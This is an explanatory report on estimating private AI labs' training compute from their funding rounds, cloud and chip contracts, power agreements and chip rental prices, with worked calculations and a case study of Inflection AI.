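# Estimating a private AI lab's training scale from its funding, compute deals and headcount

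## How money becomes training compute

Companies train AI models on specialised processors, often using thousands of them for weeks or months on a single model. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Analysts track it closely because models of the same family tend to improve predictably as it grows. Outsiders can usually estimate it fairly well when a developer publishes technical details, but some companies publish none. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), for example, has raised billions of dollars without releasing a model. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. SSI is a "neolab", a recently founded, research-first AI company outside the large established developers.

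Public information about a private AI lab is mostly financial, such as the size of a funding round or a deal with a cloud provider, though it may include a headcount. An outsider who wants to know whether the lab could be training models as large as those of OpenAI or Google therefore has to convert dollars into computing operations. The conversion takes one line of multiplication, but choosing the numbers to multiply is much harder.

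### Operations, chips and speed

Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step. *Estimation*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI to its database of models, counts such a step as two FLOP, to match how chipmakers usually report speed. Analysts write large totals in powers of ten, so 7e26 FLOP means 7 followed by 26 zeros.

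A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform each second. It depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Nvidia's H100, the industry's usual reference point, has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second with 8-bit numbers and about 990 with 16-bit numbers.

Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts need a common measure of fleet size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power the largest developers use, in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

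H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200, for instance, counts as one H100e but rents for more than an H100 because it has more memory. H100e is also defined by 8-bit speed, while much training uses 16-bit numbers. If a lab trained in 16-bit, multiplying its H100e by 1,979 teraFLOP per second overstates its training compute by a factor of two. Epoch's database counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a lab that moves its training to 8-bit can also record up to twice the FLOP on the same chips in the same time.

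No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. In *TPUv7*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) use 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia chips and think Anthropic can reach 40% on Google's.

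Part of the shortfall comes from how Nvidia calculates the advertised peak. It uses the highest clock frequency the chip can reach, even briefly, but power limits keep the chip from sustaining that speed. Patel and colleagues report that in tests designed to maximize throughput, the H100's generation of chips reached only about 80% of its advertised peak, and the next generation, Blackwell, reached between 70% and 80%. So 50% of the advertised peak is a very good result in real training, and 40% is a reasonable middle value.

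### Capacity, yearly total and largest run

Discussions of a lab's scale often slide between three quantities that can differ several times over.

Compute capacity is the stock of chips that a lab can use on a given date. The date matters when spending is growing quickly, as Anthropic's was in 2024. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, the price that Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes for 2024, Anthropic could rent an average of about 146,000 H100e. Epoch estimates that by the end of December the company was spending about $3.6 billion a year, which corresponds to 209,000 H100e, over 40% more than the year's average.

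A year's total compute is all the computation those chips do that year, including small experiments, abandoned runs, and answering customers' requests.

A lab's largest run is the training run that uses the most compute, and this is the amount people have in mind when they compare the scale of models. The largest run can use far less than the lab's full capacity. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, used 32,000. The run share is the fraction of a lab's compute over a period that goes into its largest run. An outsider can use money and contracts to estimate a lab's capacity and yearly compute, but also needs the run share to estimate the size of its largest run.

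### The conversion

The whole chain fits into one formula:

**training compute = money spent × share spent on chips ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation × run share**

Dividing dollars by the hourly price of one chip gives chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts these to chip-seconds. Multiplying chip-seconds by the chip's peak speed gives the FLOP the chips could perform in theory. Multiplying that by utilisation gives the FLOP they actually perform, and multiplying by the run share gives the FLOP used to train the largest model.

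The calculation uses money spent over a stated period, not money raised. Some of that spending goes on salaries, data and offices. OpenAI's research and development expenses were $19 billion in 2025, of which Epoch attributes about $8 billion, or roughly two-fifths, to computing. A young lab with few staff could well spend a larger share on chips. Setting both this share and the run share to 100% gives a ceiling, the most training compute that the evidence allows. Real run shares are lower, often by a lot. Chips that sit idle between runs also lower the run share, because the lab still pays for those hours.

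Converting spending into compute requires the price and peak speed of the same chip. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, rented for about $3.30 an hour in August 2025, compared with $1.30 for an H100. The GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so pairing its price with the H100's speed would understate the compute by a factor of about 2.5.

Take a lab that spends $1 billion entirely on chips at $2 per H100e-hour, trains in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, and puts everything into one run:

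- $1 billion ÷ $2 = 500 million chip-hours
- 500 million × 3,600 = 1.8e12 chip-seconds
- 1.8e12 × 990e12 FLOP per second = 1.8e27 FLOP at peak speed
- 1.8e27 × 40% = about 7e26 FLOP

At 30% utilisation the result falls to 5e26, and at 50% it rises to 9e26. If the lab trained in 8-bit precision at the same 40% utilisation, the result would be 1.4e27.

This calculation leaves out how long the training run lasts. Five hundred million chip-hours could be 57,000 chips running for a year or 208,000 chips running for 100 days. A developer that spends a whole year on one run delays both the model and whatever it would have learned from it. If the lab instead spreads its $1 billion evenly over a year of computing, dividing by $2 per chip-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 57,000 H100e. That is three and a half times the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest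 known runs of 2024. In 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those chips would deliver about 2e26 FLOP.

A billion dollars supports 7e26 FLOP if the lab can spend it all on one training run, and 2e26 if the lab spreads it evenly over a year of rental and trains for 100 days. Reaching the larger figure in 100 days would take 208,000 H100e, about as many as Epoch estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2024. A lab would struggle to rent that many for so short a time. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most large cloud providers prefer commitments of at least a year, and ideally two or three. The smaller figure is therefore more realistic for a neolab with a yearly computing budget.

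### What a chip-hour costs

Price has changed more than any other factor. One-year rentals of the H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024. Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024, with a 90% interval of $1.50 to $2.50. This is below the market rate because large customers get discounts on multi-year contracts and because Anthropic uses some Google and Amazon chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. However, a reported computing bill may include costs beyond the chips, which raises the effective price. For long contracts in 2025, Epoch uses $1.20 to $1.50, based on SemiAnalysis' August 2025 survey and lowered to account for contracts that run up to six years.

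Google's chips can be cheaper still. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays $1.60 per hour for each rented TPUv7. At 2.3 H100e per chip, this is about $0.70 per H100e-hour, so a billion dollars would buy nearly three times the compute in the example above. Their estimate is at the low end of the prices they have heard for outside customers, so a smaller lab should expect to pay more. Even so, an outsider who doesn't know which chips a lab rents may be wrong about the price by a factor of two or more.

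Prices then began to rise. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers, found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when demand for AI services had left hardly any capacity to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and the index is not the one SemiAnalysis runs, so the increase from $2.35 to $2.74 is only approximate. The upward direction is well supported, though. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put the H100's increase since January at 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. IntuitionLabs found that the cloud provider Runpod's list price for an H100-hour rose from $3.29 in August to $3.99 in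 October.

List prices like these are a poor guide to what a lab pays. The median advertised rate in mid-October was $3.53, compared with $2.74 in completed rentals, and privately negotiated contracts make up most of the market by value.

Prices rose faster for newer chips. Andreessen Horowitz put the increase for the B200, another Blackwell chip, at 120% since January. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median posted price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Both medians depend on which listings exist in a given month.

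Prices clearly fell only at the end of the period. Renting a B300, a later Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A year earlier it had cost $4.55. The fall followed new American export rules that left data centres in Asia with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms. Overall, prices in late 2026 were well above those of late 2025 but had perhaps begun to ease.

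Contract length affects price nearly as much as the date does. From October 2026 Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch counts as about 280,000 H100e. This works out to $4.50 per H100e-hour, far above the H100 index. Much of the gap is probably due to the short commitment, since the deal can be ended on ninety days' notice after an initial period. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared contracts by price per megawatt of data-centre power and found that five-year deals cost between a quarter and just under half as much as three-to-six-month deals. Some of that difference may reflect when the contracts were signed rather than their length.

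Chinese quotes show a much smaller discount for longer leases. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* gives 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour for five years, only about 3% less than a one-year lease in another region. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily price assessments for rented chips in late 2026, lists chip generation, provider, type of service and contract structure as reasons buyers find costs hard to compare.

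The table converts several of these prices into what $1 billion buys, assuming, as in the example, 16-bit training, 40% utilisation and all the compute going to one run. In the B300 row, each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, which is Epoch's approximate figure for the closely related GB300.

| Price | Dollars per H100e-hour | FLOP from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's average in 2024 (Epoch AI) | 1.95 | 7e26 |
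| Long contracts in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.20–1.50 | 9e26 to 1.2e27 |
| Anthropic's rented TPUs, late 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | about 0.70 | 2e27 |
| One-year H100 contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | 1.70 | 8e26 |
| One-year H100 contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 | 6e26 |
| Completed H100 rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | 5e26 |
| B300 index, late November 2026 (The Business Times) | about 2.90 | 5e26 |
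| Google's deal with SpaceX, from October 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 4.50 | 3e26 |

An outsider should therefore choose the price based on when the lab signed its contract and how long the contract lasts, if known. SemiAnalysis finds that smaller AI labs mostly sign contracts of one to three years, with a growing number committing for more than four. A lab that locked in a fixed price for three years in August 2025 would still pay around $1.30 in late 2026, when a new customer pays at least twice that. If the terms are secret, an outsider calculating a ceiling on the lab's compute has to use the lowest price the lab could plausibly have obtained.

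### When the developer publishes its hardware

Estimating compute from money is a substitute for a more direct calculation. When a developer reports which chips it used and for how long, Epoch multiplies chips by time, peak speed and utilisation, and needs no spending figures. For example, OpenAI reported training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP per second. Epoch assumed 16-bit training and 30% utilisation and got 8.1e21 FLOP. When utilisation is the only real unknown, Epoch is 90% confident that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true value.

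If the developer publishes the model's design and the amount of training data, Epoch prefers to count the operations directly. A language model performs about two FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside it) to process each token, or word fragment, and about four more to learn from it. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens × the number of passes over the data, and the calculation requires no guess about utilisation. If the developer discloses little, Epoch can still infer compute from benchmark scores, as long as someone has been able to test the model. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 rests on second-hand reports about hardware and duration. Epoch labels it speculative, a label that allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction.

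None of these methods works for a lab that releases no model and reports no hardware. An outsider has to estimate the largest run's chip-time from the share of money spent on chips, the price of a chip-hour and the share of chip-time that went to that run, and then guess precision and utilisation. Errors in these factors multiply, so someone who assumes a price 30% too low and a run share double the true figure will overstate the largest run's compute almost threefold.

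## What raised capital can and cannot bound

Converting dollars to training compute starts with the amount a lab spent, but private labs seldom publish their spending and instead announce what they raise. The amount raised is usually larger, sometimes several times larger, so it is useful mainly as an upper limit on a lab's compute.

### What counts as raised

A lab's raised capital is the total that investors have agreed to pay it for new shares across all its funding rounds. Money that an investor pays an employee or an earlier shareholder for existing shares doesn't count, because none of it reaches the lab. A round that the lab is still negotiating also doesn't count until investors sign. For example, *当估值变成招聘工具*, a September 2026 article on the Chinese news site 新浪科技, reported that Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean founded after leaving Google, planned to raise $1 billion.

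Headlines often lead with a lab's valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. It measures what investors think the company is worth, and the lab can't spend it. Ineffable Intelligence, a London neolab, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Flapping Airplanes, another neolab, raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2026) reposted. Using the valuation instead of the capital raised to estimate compute would overstate it by a factor of about 4.5 for Ineffable and 8 for Flapping Airplanes.

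Cash received can lag far behind the announced sum. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in 2026, but Peers pointed out in *OpenAI's Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021* that this figure was a total of commitments. Amazon had committed $50 billion of it but was paying only $15 billion upfront. Spending is lower still, because a lab that raises money for several years of research keeps much of it in the bank.

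Borrowing is separate from all of these. A loan isn't part of raised capital as defined here, but it buys chips just as well.

### The argument for a ceiling

The reasoning from capital to compute is short:

- A lab without revenue can't spend more than it has raised or borrowed.
- Every chip-hour costs at least some known price.
- So the lab's total chip-hours since its founding can't exceed its raised and borrowed money divided by that price. Converted to FLOP at the best realistic utilisation, this gives a ceiling on all the compute it has ever used, and its largest run can't exceed that total.

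An upper bound on a lab's spending has to include any revenue as well as the capital it has raised. When investors pay in instalments, counting the whole announced sum overstates what the lab could have spent so far, but the upper bound still holds. If the payment schedule is public, an outsider can tighten the bound by leaving out payments not yet made.

Overlooking borrowing is a more serious error because it sets the ceiling too low. Large loans tend to make the news, but supplier credit often doesn't. A cloud provider that lets a lab use chips now and pay later is lending the lab money. If a lab uses $400 million of computing a year and pays for it three months after use, it has used $100 million more at any given time than it has paid for.

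A lab can lease a site that it could not afford to build. OpenAI has a 20-year lease on a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, according to the Russian-language report *Nvidia вкладывает ещё $1,5 млрд в SB Energy со скидкой 90%* (2026). Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest known AI data centre, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. At the same cost per gigawatt, the Ohio campus would cost about $320 billion, more than two and a half times OpenAI's $122 billion round. Raised capital therefore limits how long a lab can keep paying for chips, but not how many it can use on a given day.

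Buying chips doesn't let a young lab exceed the ceiling either. New Carlisle, which has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, cost about $50,000 per H100 equivalent. Spread over one year of continuous use, that is $5.70 per hour, before electricity. The hourly cost falls to $1.50, the upper end of Epoch's range for long rental contracts in 2025, only after nearly four years of continuous use. Most neolabs are younger than that, so the rental price is the right one to use for them.

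### Investors who sell computing

The price floor is the weakest part of the argument, because the companies that invest in AI labs often supply the labs' chips too. The best evidence on these deals comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to supply information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

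The partnerships required the developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, which the staff call "circular spending". Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to press reports the staff collected, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion in two equal parts, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting anything it promised in return for the second part.

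An outsider who adds funding and cloud deals together will count much of this money twice. Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon, so Anthropic may have had only $4 billion to spend, rather than $8 billion. It is safer to count money only when it comes in and to use cloud contracts to see where it goes. Anthropic committed to spend more with Google than Google had invested, so the difference had to come from other investors or from customers, and an outsider who has counted those sources has already counted it.

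An outsider could also easily count a chip supplier's investment twice, once as funding and again as chips. Nvidia put $800 million into one funding round of the neolab Reflection AI (Palazzolo, *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*). Nvidia also took a stake in SSI, which said the money would let it expand its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

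Documents that the FTC obtained suggest that the cloud companies' investments and cloud contracts are linked, although at least one of the companies has said publicly that they are separate and that different teams negotiate them. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Another saw little risk in building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

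Discounts lower the price floor. FTC staff found that some of the discounts for partners were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones. Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment, and at that discount a dollar buys 2.3 times as much computing. The FTC didn't study what the same providers offer other large customers in private, so outsiders can't tell how unusual the partners' prices were. Some help had no hourly price. Microsoft, for example, built one of the world's five largest publicly disclosed supercomputers exclusively for OpenAI.

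Some investors pay partly in cloud credits, which the lab can spend only with the provider that issued them. If the provider redeems them at list price, $100 million in credits buys less computing than $100 million in cash would elsewhere. An outsider estimating a ceiling should still treat credits as cash.

How far these findings apply to neolabs is uncertain. The FTC studied two of the most prominent developers, its information from the companies ends in September 2024, and it redacted many contract terms. A new lab with no model to share has less to offer a cloud provider, so I expect it to get worse terms.

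### Inflection AI's ceiling and its real run

Inflection AI shows how loose the ceiling that capital sets on training compute can be, because the company later published the compute used for one of its models. It was founded in early 2022 and offered a free chatbot. In June 2023 it announced a $1.3 billion round, which brought its total to $1.525 billion, and said it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave. The round was a mix of cash and cloud credits, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*, and co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said most of it would go into the cluster.

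On 22 November 2023, Inflection AI announced that it had finished training its next model. The announcement, *Inflection-2* (2023), reports that the model was trained on 5,000 H100s, mostly in 8-bit precision, using about 1e25 FLOP.

Setting every factor in Inflection's favour means assuming a large discount on 2023's rental price of about $3 an hour, say to $2, along with 8-bit training, 50% utilisation and no other expenses:

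- $1.525 billion ÷ $2 = 763 million chip-hours
- 763 million × 3,600 = 2.7e12 chip-seconds
- 2.7e12 × 1,979e12 FLOP per second = 5.4e27 FLOP at peak speed
- 5.4e27 × 50% = 2.7e27 FLOP

The ceiling implied by Inflection's funding was about 270 times the compute its training run actually used. At $3 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the ceiling would still have been about 145 times too high. On those assumptions, the run needed about 3.5 million chip-hours, or about $10 million of computing, which is less than 1% of what Inflection had raised.

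Part of the gap is due to the short time between the funding round and the finished model. Shin and Kahn reported the round in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn* (2023) on 29 June, 146 days before Inflection announced the model. Using 763 million chip-hours in 146 days would have required about 218,000 H100s, ten times as many as in the cluster Inflection was building.

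Another part is money that Inflection never spent. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid it about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, says Inflection would use its gains and its cash on hand to pay investors $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in. Even at $1.10, repaying $1.525 billion takes about $1.68 billion. Microsoft's payment covers $650 million, so just over $1 billion would have to come from cash on hand. If so, Inflection had spent no more than about $500 million in two years. The inference fails if the payout excluded some investors, such as Microsoft, but Mascarenhas and Holmes also report that Inflection told investors they would recover their full investment and more.

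The table narrows the ceiling step by step, keeping 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation throughout.

| Assumption | Most FLOP possible | Multiple of the real run |
|---|---|---|
| All $1.525 billion goes on chips at $2 an hour | 2.7e27 | 270 |
| Only $500 million goes on chips at $2 an hour | 9e26 | 90 |
| All 22,000 H100s run for 146 days | 2.7e26 | 27 |
| 5,000 H100s run for 146 days | 6e25 | 6 |
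| Training compute that Inflection reported | 1e25 | 1 |

Even the 22,000-chip row is an overestimate. Two days before news of the round, Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) gave the cluster's size as just over 3,500 H100s, and in November the company was still looking forward to training on all 22,000. The remaining factor of six comes from duration and utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s reach 1e25 FLOP in about 29 days.

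Capital predicted the size of the announced cluster quite well. At New Carlisle's $50,000 per H100e, $1.3 billion buys 26,000 chips, and Inflection announced 22,000. Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs* made a similar calculation at the time, using a price of over $30,000 per H100, and predicted that the chips and the hardware around them would take up most of the round. But nobody could tell from the funding how much of the cluster would exist by November, or how little of it one model would use.

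Technical errors could have made the estimate even less accurate. Tom's Hardware gave the cluster's 16-bit speed as 43.5 exaFLOP (billion billion FLOP) per second, about twice Inflection's own figure of 22. The higher figure appears to include the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros and which ordinary training doesn't use. A forum essay, *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, estimated the company's computing speed from three kinds of data, and its answers ranged over about two orders of magnitude. Its central guess of 4e18 FLOP per second matches 5,000 H100s training in 8-bit at 40% utilisation. The match is partly luck, because one of the three estimates used five times the H100's 8-bit peak speed.

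### Why capital sets no floor

The amount a lab has raised sets no lower bound above zero on its training compute, because the lab doesn't have to spend the money on training a large model, or any model. It can leave the money in the bank, as Inflection seems to have done with about two-thirds of its capital, or spend it on payroll or thousands of small experiments. Flapping Airplanes followed its $180 million round with one of $1 billion later in 2026, and according to Ámbito's *Neolabs* it aims to find ways of training and running models with less data and computing power.

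Money from a cloud provider comes closest to an exception, since the lab may have to spend much of it on computing. But the commitments the FTC describes also cover answering users' requests and storing data, so they set a minimum for the lab's total cloud spending, not for the size of its largest training run.

Capital gives the most useful ceiling on training scale when a lab has raised little. Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. At the lowest price in the previous section, about $0.70 per H100e-hour for Anthropic's rented TPUs, a run of that size would cost about $100 million, assuming 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. A lab that has raised and borrowed less than that almost certainly hasn't done such a run, unless somebody supplied it with chips for even less. At $2 an hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the same run would cost about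 $700 million. If a lab's capital is between those two sums, we can't tell from that alone whether it could have paid for the run.

### How much the neolabs have raised

According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had started over a two-year period and together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, so raised capital is close to the whole budget for most of them.

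The average is about $790 million per lab, but few labs are near it. SSI accounts for $8 billion, over a third of the total, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, accounts for another $2 billion. The other 27 labs account for $13 billion, an average of about $480 million, but they also vary widely. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, while Mirendil raised $200 million in June.

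Other counts give very different totals. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the neolab* counts more than 40 labs that raised $40 billion over three years. Leonis Capital, another venture investor, counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, including labs working on robotics and AI for science. *The Virgin Unicorns* (Etzioni, 2026) finds more than $29 billion in twelve labs without a product, which is more than The Economist found in 29. The definitions clearly differ, so one can infer little about any particular lab from a sector total.

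Whether a typical neolab could afford a frontier-scale run also depends on which cost estimate is right. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and said it could soon approach $1 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in April 2024 that the cost would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A lab with $480 million might be able to pay for one such run on Axios' figures, but would have little left for anything else. SSI is the only neolab named here that could pay for one on Amodei's figures.

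## Reading cloud, chip and power agreements

A compute agreement is a contract or announced partnership that gives a lab access to chips. It is more direct evidence of a lab's capacity than funding is, because it is entirely for computing. Some companies publish the number of chips, others the payment or the amount of electrical power, and some publish no size. Each kind of disclosure needs its own conversion to H100e. The result is the capacity the agreement promises, which can be several times what the lab is running today.

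### Agreements with no stated size

Some announcements reveal little beyond the supplier's name. SSI's agreements with Google and Nvidia are examples, since an outsider can't work out the size of a promised tenfold expansion in compute without knowing the starting point. The outsider then has to estimate compute from the lab's capital. The supplier's name still helps a little, because it suggests which chips the lab is renting and therefore what it pays. Anthropic's price for Google's chips is roughly half what long contracts for Nvidia chips cost in 2025, so the same capital gives a higher upper limit on compute for a lab that uses Google's cloud.

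### Dollars over a term

If the companies announce a total price and an end date, the conversion is:

**H100e = total payment ÷ years ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ price per H100e-hour**

In late 2025, Meta agreed to buy $14.2 billion of computing from the cloud provider CoreWeave through the end of 2031, which Epoch AI calculates is $2.3 billion a year. Epoch puts the price of long contracts signed in 2025 at $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, so the annual spending pays for 175,000 to 220,000 H100e.

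An agreement's length matters as much as its total value. Meta reportedly also agreed to buy $20 billion of computing from Oracle over an unspecified period. Spread over six years, that would pay for about 280,000 H100e at the middle of Epoch's price range, and over three years it would pay for twice as many. Someone calculating a ceiling should therefore assume the shortest plausible term.

### Monthly payments

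If an agreement states a monthly fee, a lab's rate of spending can be calculated without knowing the contract's length, but the price per unit of compute is still uncertain. Reflection AI, a neolab that develops open-source models, announced in June 2026 that it would rent chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), it pays $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, mainly for Nvidia GB300s. The evidence for these terms is weaker than for SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google, which SpaceX disclosed in regulatory filings. Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026) attributes Reflection's terms to materials that CNBC viewed, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

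A month has 730 hours on average, and the survey that Epoch uses put the price of a GB300 at $3.96 an hour in August 2025. So, at 2025 prices:

- $150 million ÷ 730 = about $205,000 an hour
- $205,000 ÷ $3.96 = about 52,000 GB300s
- 52,000 × 2.5 H100e per chip = about 130,000 H100e

Reflection signed in June 2026, however, after rents had risen a lot. By then SpaceX was charging Google $4.50 per H100e-hour, and at that rate Reflection's $150 million would rent only about 18,000 chips, or 45,000 H100e.

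Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX gives another price. SpaceX first disclosed it in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The passage Willison (2026) quotes from the original S-1 gives a fee of $1.25 billion a month but no chip count. According to the investment newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, a revised version added that the fee covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Robonomics assumes that 200,000 are H100s and H200s and the other 125,000 are GB200s or GB300s. This mix comes to about 515,000 H100e, so Anthropic pays about $3.30 per H100e-hour. At that price, Reflection would get about 60,000 H100e.

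SpaceX published both the fee and the number of chips in Anthropic's agreement, so the agreement can also be used to test the conversion from fee to chips. Applying Epoch's 2025 price range to the fee gives 1.1 to 1.4 million H100e, more than twice the 515,000 implied by the chip count. Even $2.35, the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, gives 730,000, which is about 40% too high. Reflection has the same supplier and a similar right to leave early, so it probably pays a similar premium over these prices, and 45,000 to 60,000 H100e is a better estimate for it than 130,000.

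The estimate of what Reflection could train depends on which price is used. In a 100-day run at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 130,000 H100e would deliver about 4.4e26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's estimated 5e26. With 45,000 H100e, the same run would reach only 1.5e26.

It is easy to confuse a contract's total value with its yearly payments. Robonomics estimates that Reflection's payments buy 140 to 250 megawatts of capacity, but it divides the whole contract, $6.3 billion over three and a half years, by what SpaceX's other customers pay per gigawatt per year. Dividing Reflection's yearly payment of $1.8 billion by the same prices gives 41 to 72 megawatts.

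### Numbers of chips

A chip count is the easiest disclosure to convert, because the calculation needs no price:

**H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip**

In October 2025 Anthropic and Google announced an agreement for up to one million of Google's TPUs. Patel and colleagues identify the chip as the TPUv7, so the full million would be equivalent to 2.3 million H100s.

According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic buys 400,000 of the chips in finished racks from Broadcom, Google's chip-making partner, for about $10 billion, and puts them in data centres that other companies provide. It rents the other 600,000 through Google's cloud, for a total they estimate at $42 billion. At their estimated price of $1.60 per chip-hour, these chips cost $8.4 billion a year, so $42 billion would last about five years.

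Here a conversion from dollars would have erred in the opposite direction, giving too low an estimate. At Epoch's 2025 price range, $8.4 billion a year buys only 640,000 to 800,000 H100e. The rented TPUs amount to 1.38 million H100e, about twice as many, because Google's chips are much cheaper per operation. An outsider who knows the number and type of chips can avoid this error.

A chip count is less informative if the agreement doesn't name the chip type. Google's contract with SpaceX covers "about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs", according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). If they were all H100s, Google would get 110,000 H100e, but Epoch's figure is 280,000 because it assumes they are Blackwell chips. Robonomics also says Colossus 2 contains mainly GB200s and GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, so Epoch is probably right.

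### Electrical power

Companies increasingly describe their largest agreements in gigawatts. The conversion is:

**H100e = megawatts × H100e per megawatt**

In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia announced a partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the successor to Blackwell. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 provided about 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, one gigawatt would provide about 945,000 H100e.

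That mix contained many older chips, which do less computing per watt. In Epoch's figures, an H100 uses 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment, so a megawatt provides about 690 H100e. A GB200 uses 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt provides about 1,210. Vera Rubin should be more efficient than the GB200, so a gigawatt of it should provide at least 1.2 million H100e. If the improvement matched that from the H100 to the GB200, a factor of about 1.8, the figure would be 2.1 million.

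Anthropic's TPUs show that a correction of this size is realistic. Patel and colleagues put the million TPUs at more than one gigawatt. At Epoch's 945 H100e per megawatt, one gigawatt would be 945,000 H100e, but the chip count gives 2.3 million. The chips could draw well over a gigawatt, which would explain some of the gap. The rest would be because the TPUv7 is more efficient than the older chips in Epoch's mix.

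"Gigawatt" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the power drawn by the computing equipment alone or by the whole site, including cooling. Epoch allows for the whole site to draw between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much as the equipment. If Thinking Machines' gigawatt covers the whole site, the minimum of 1.2 million H100e falls to between 700,000 and 1.1 million.

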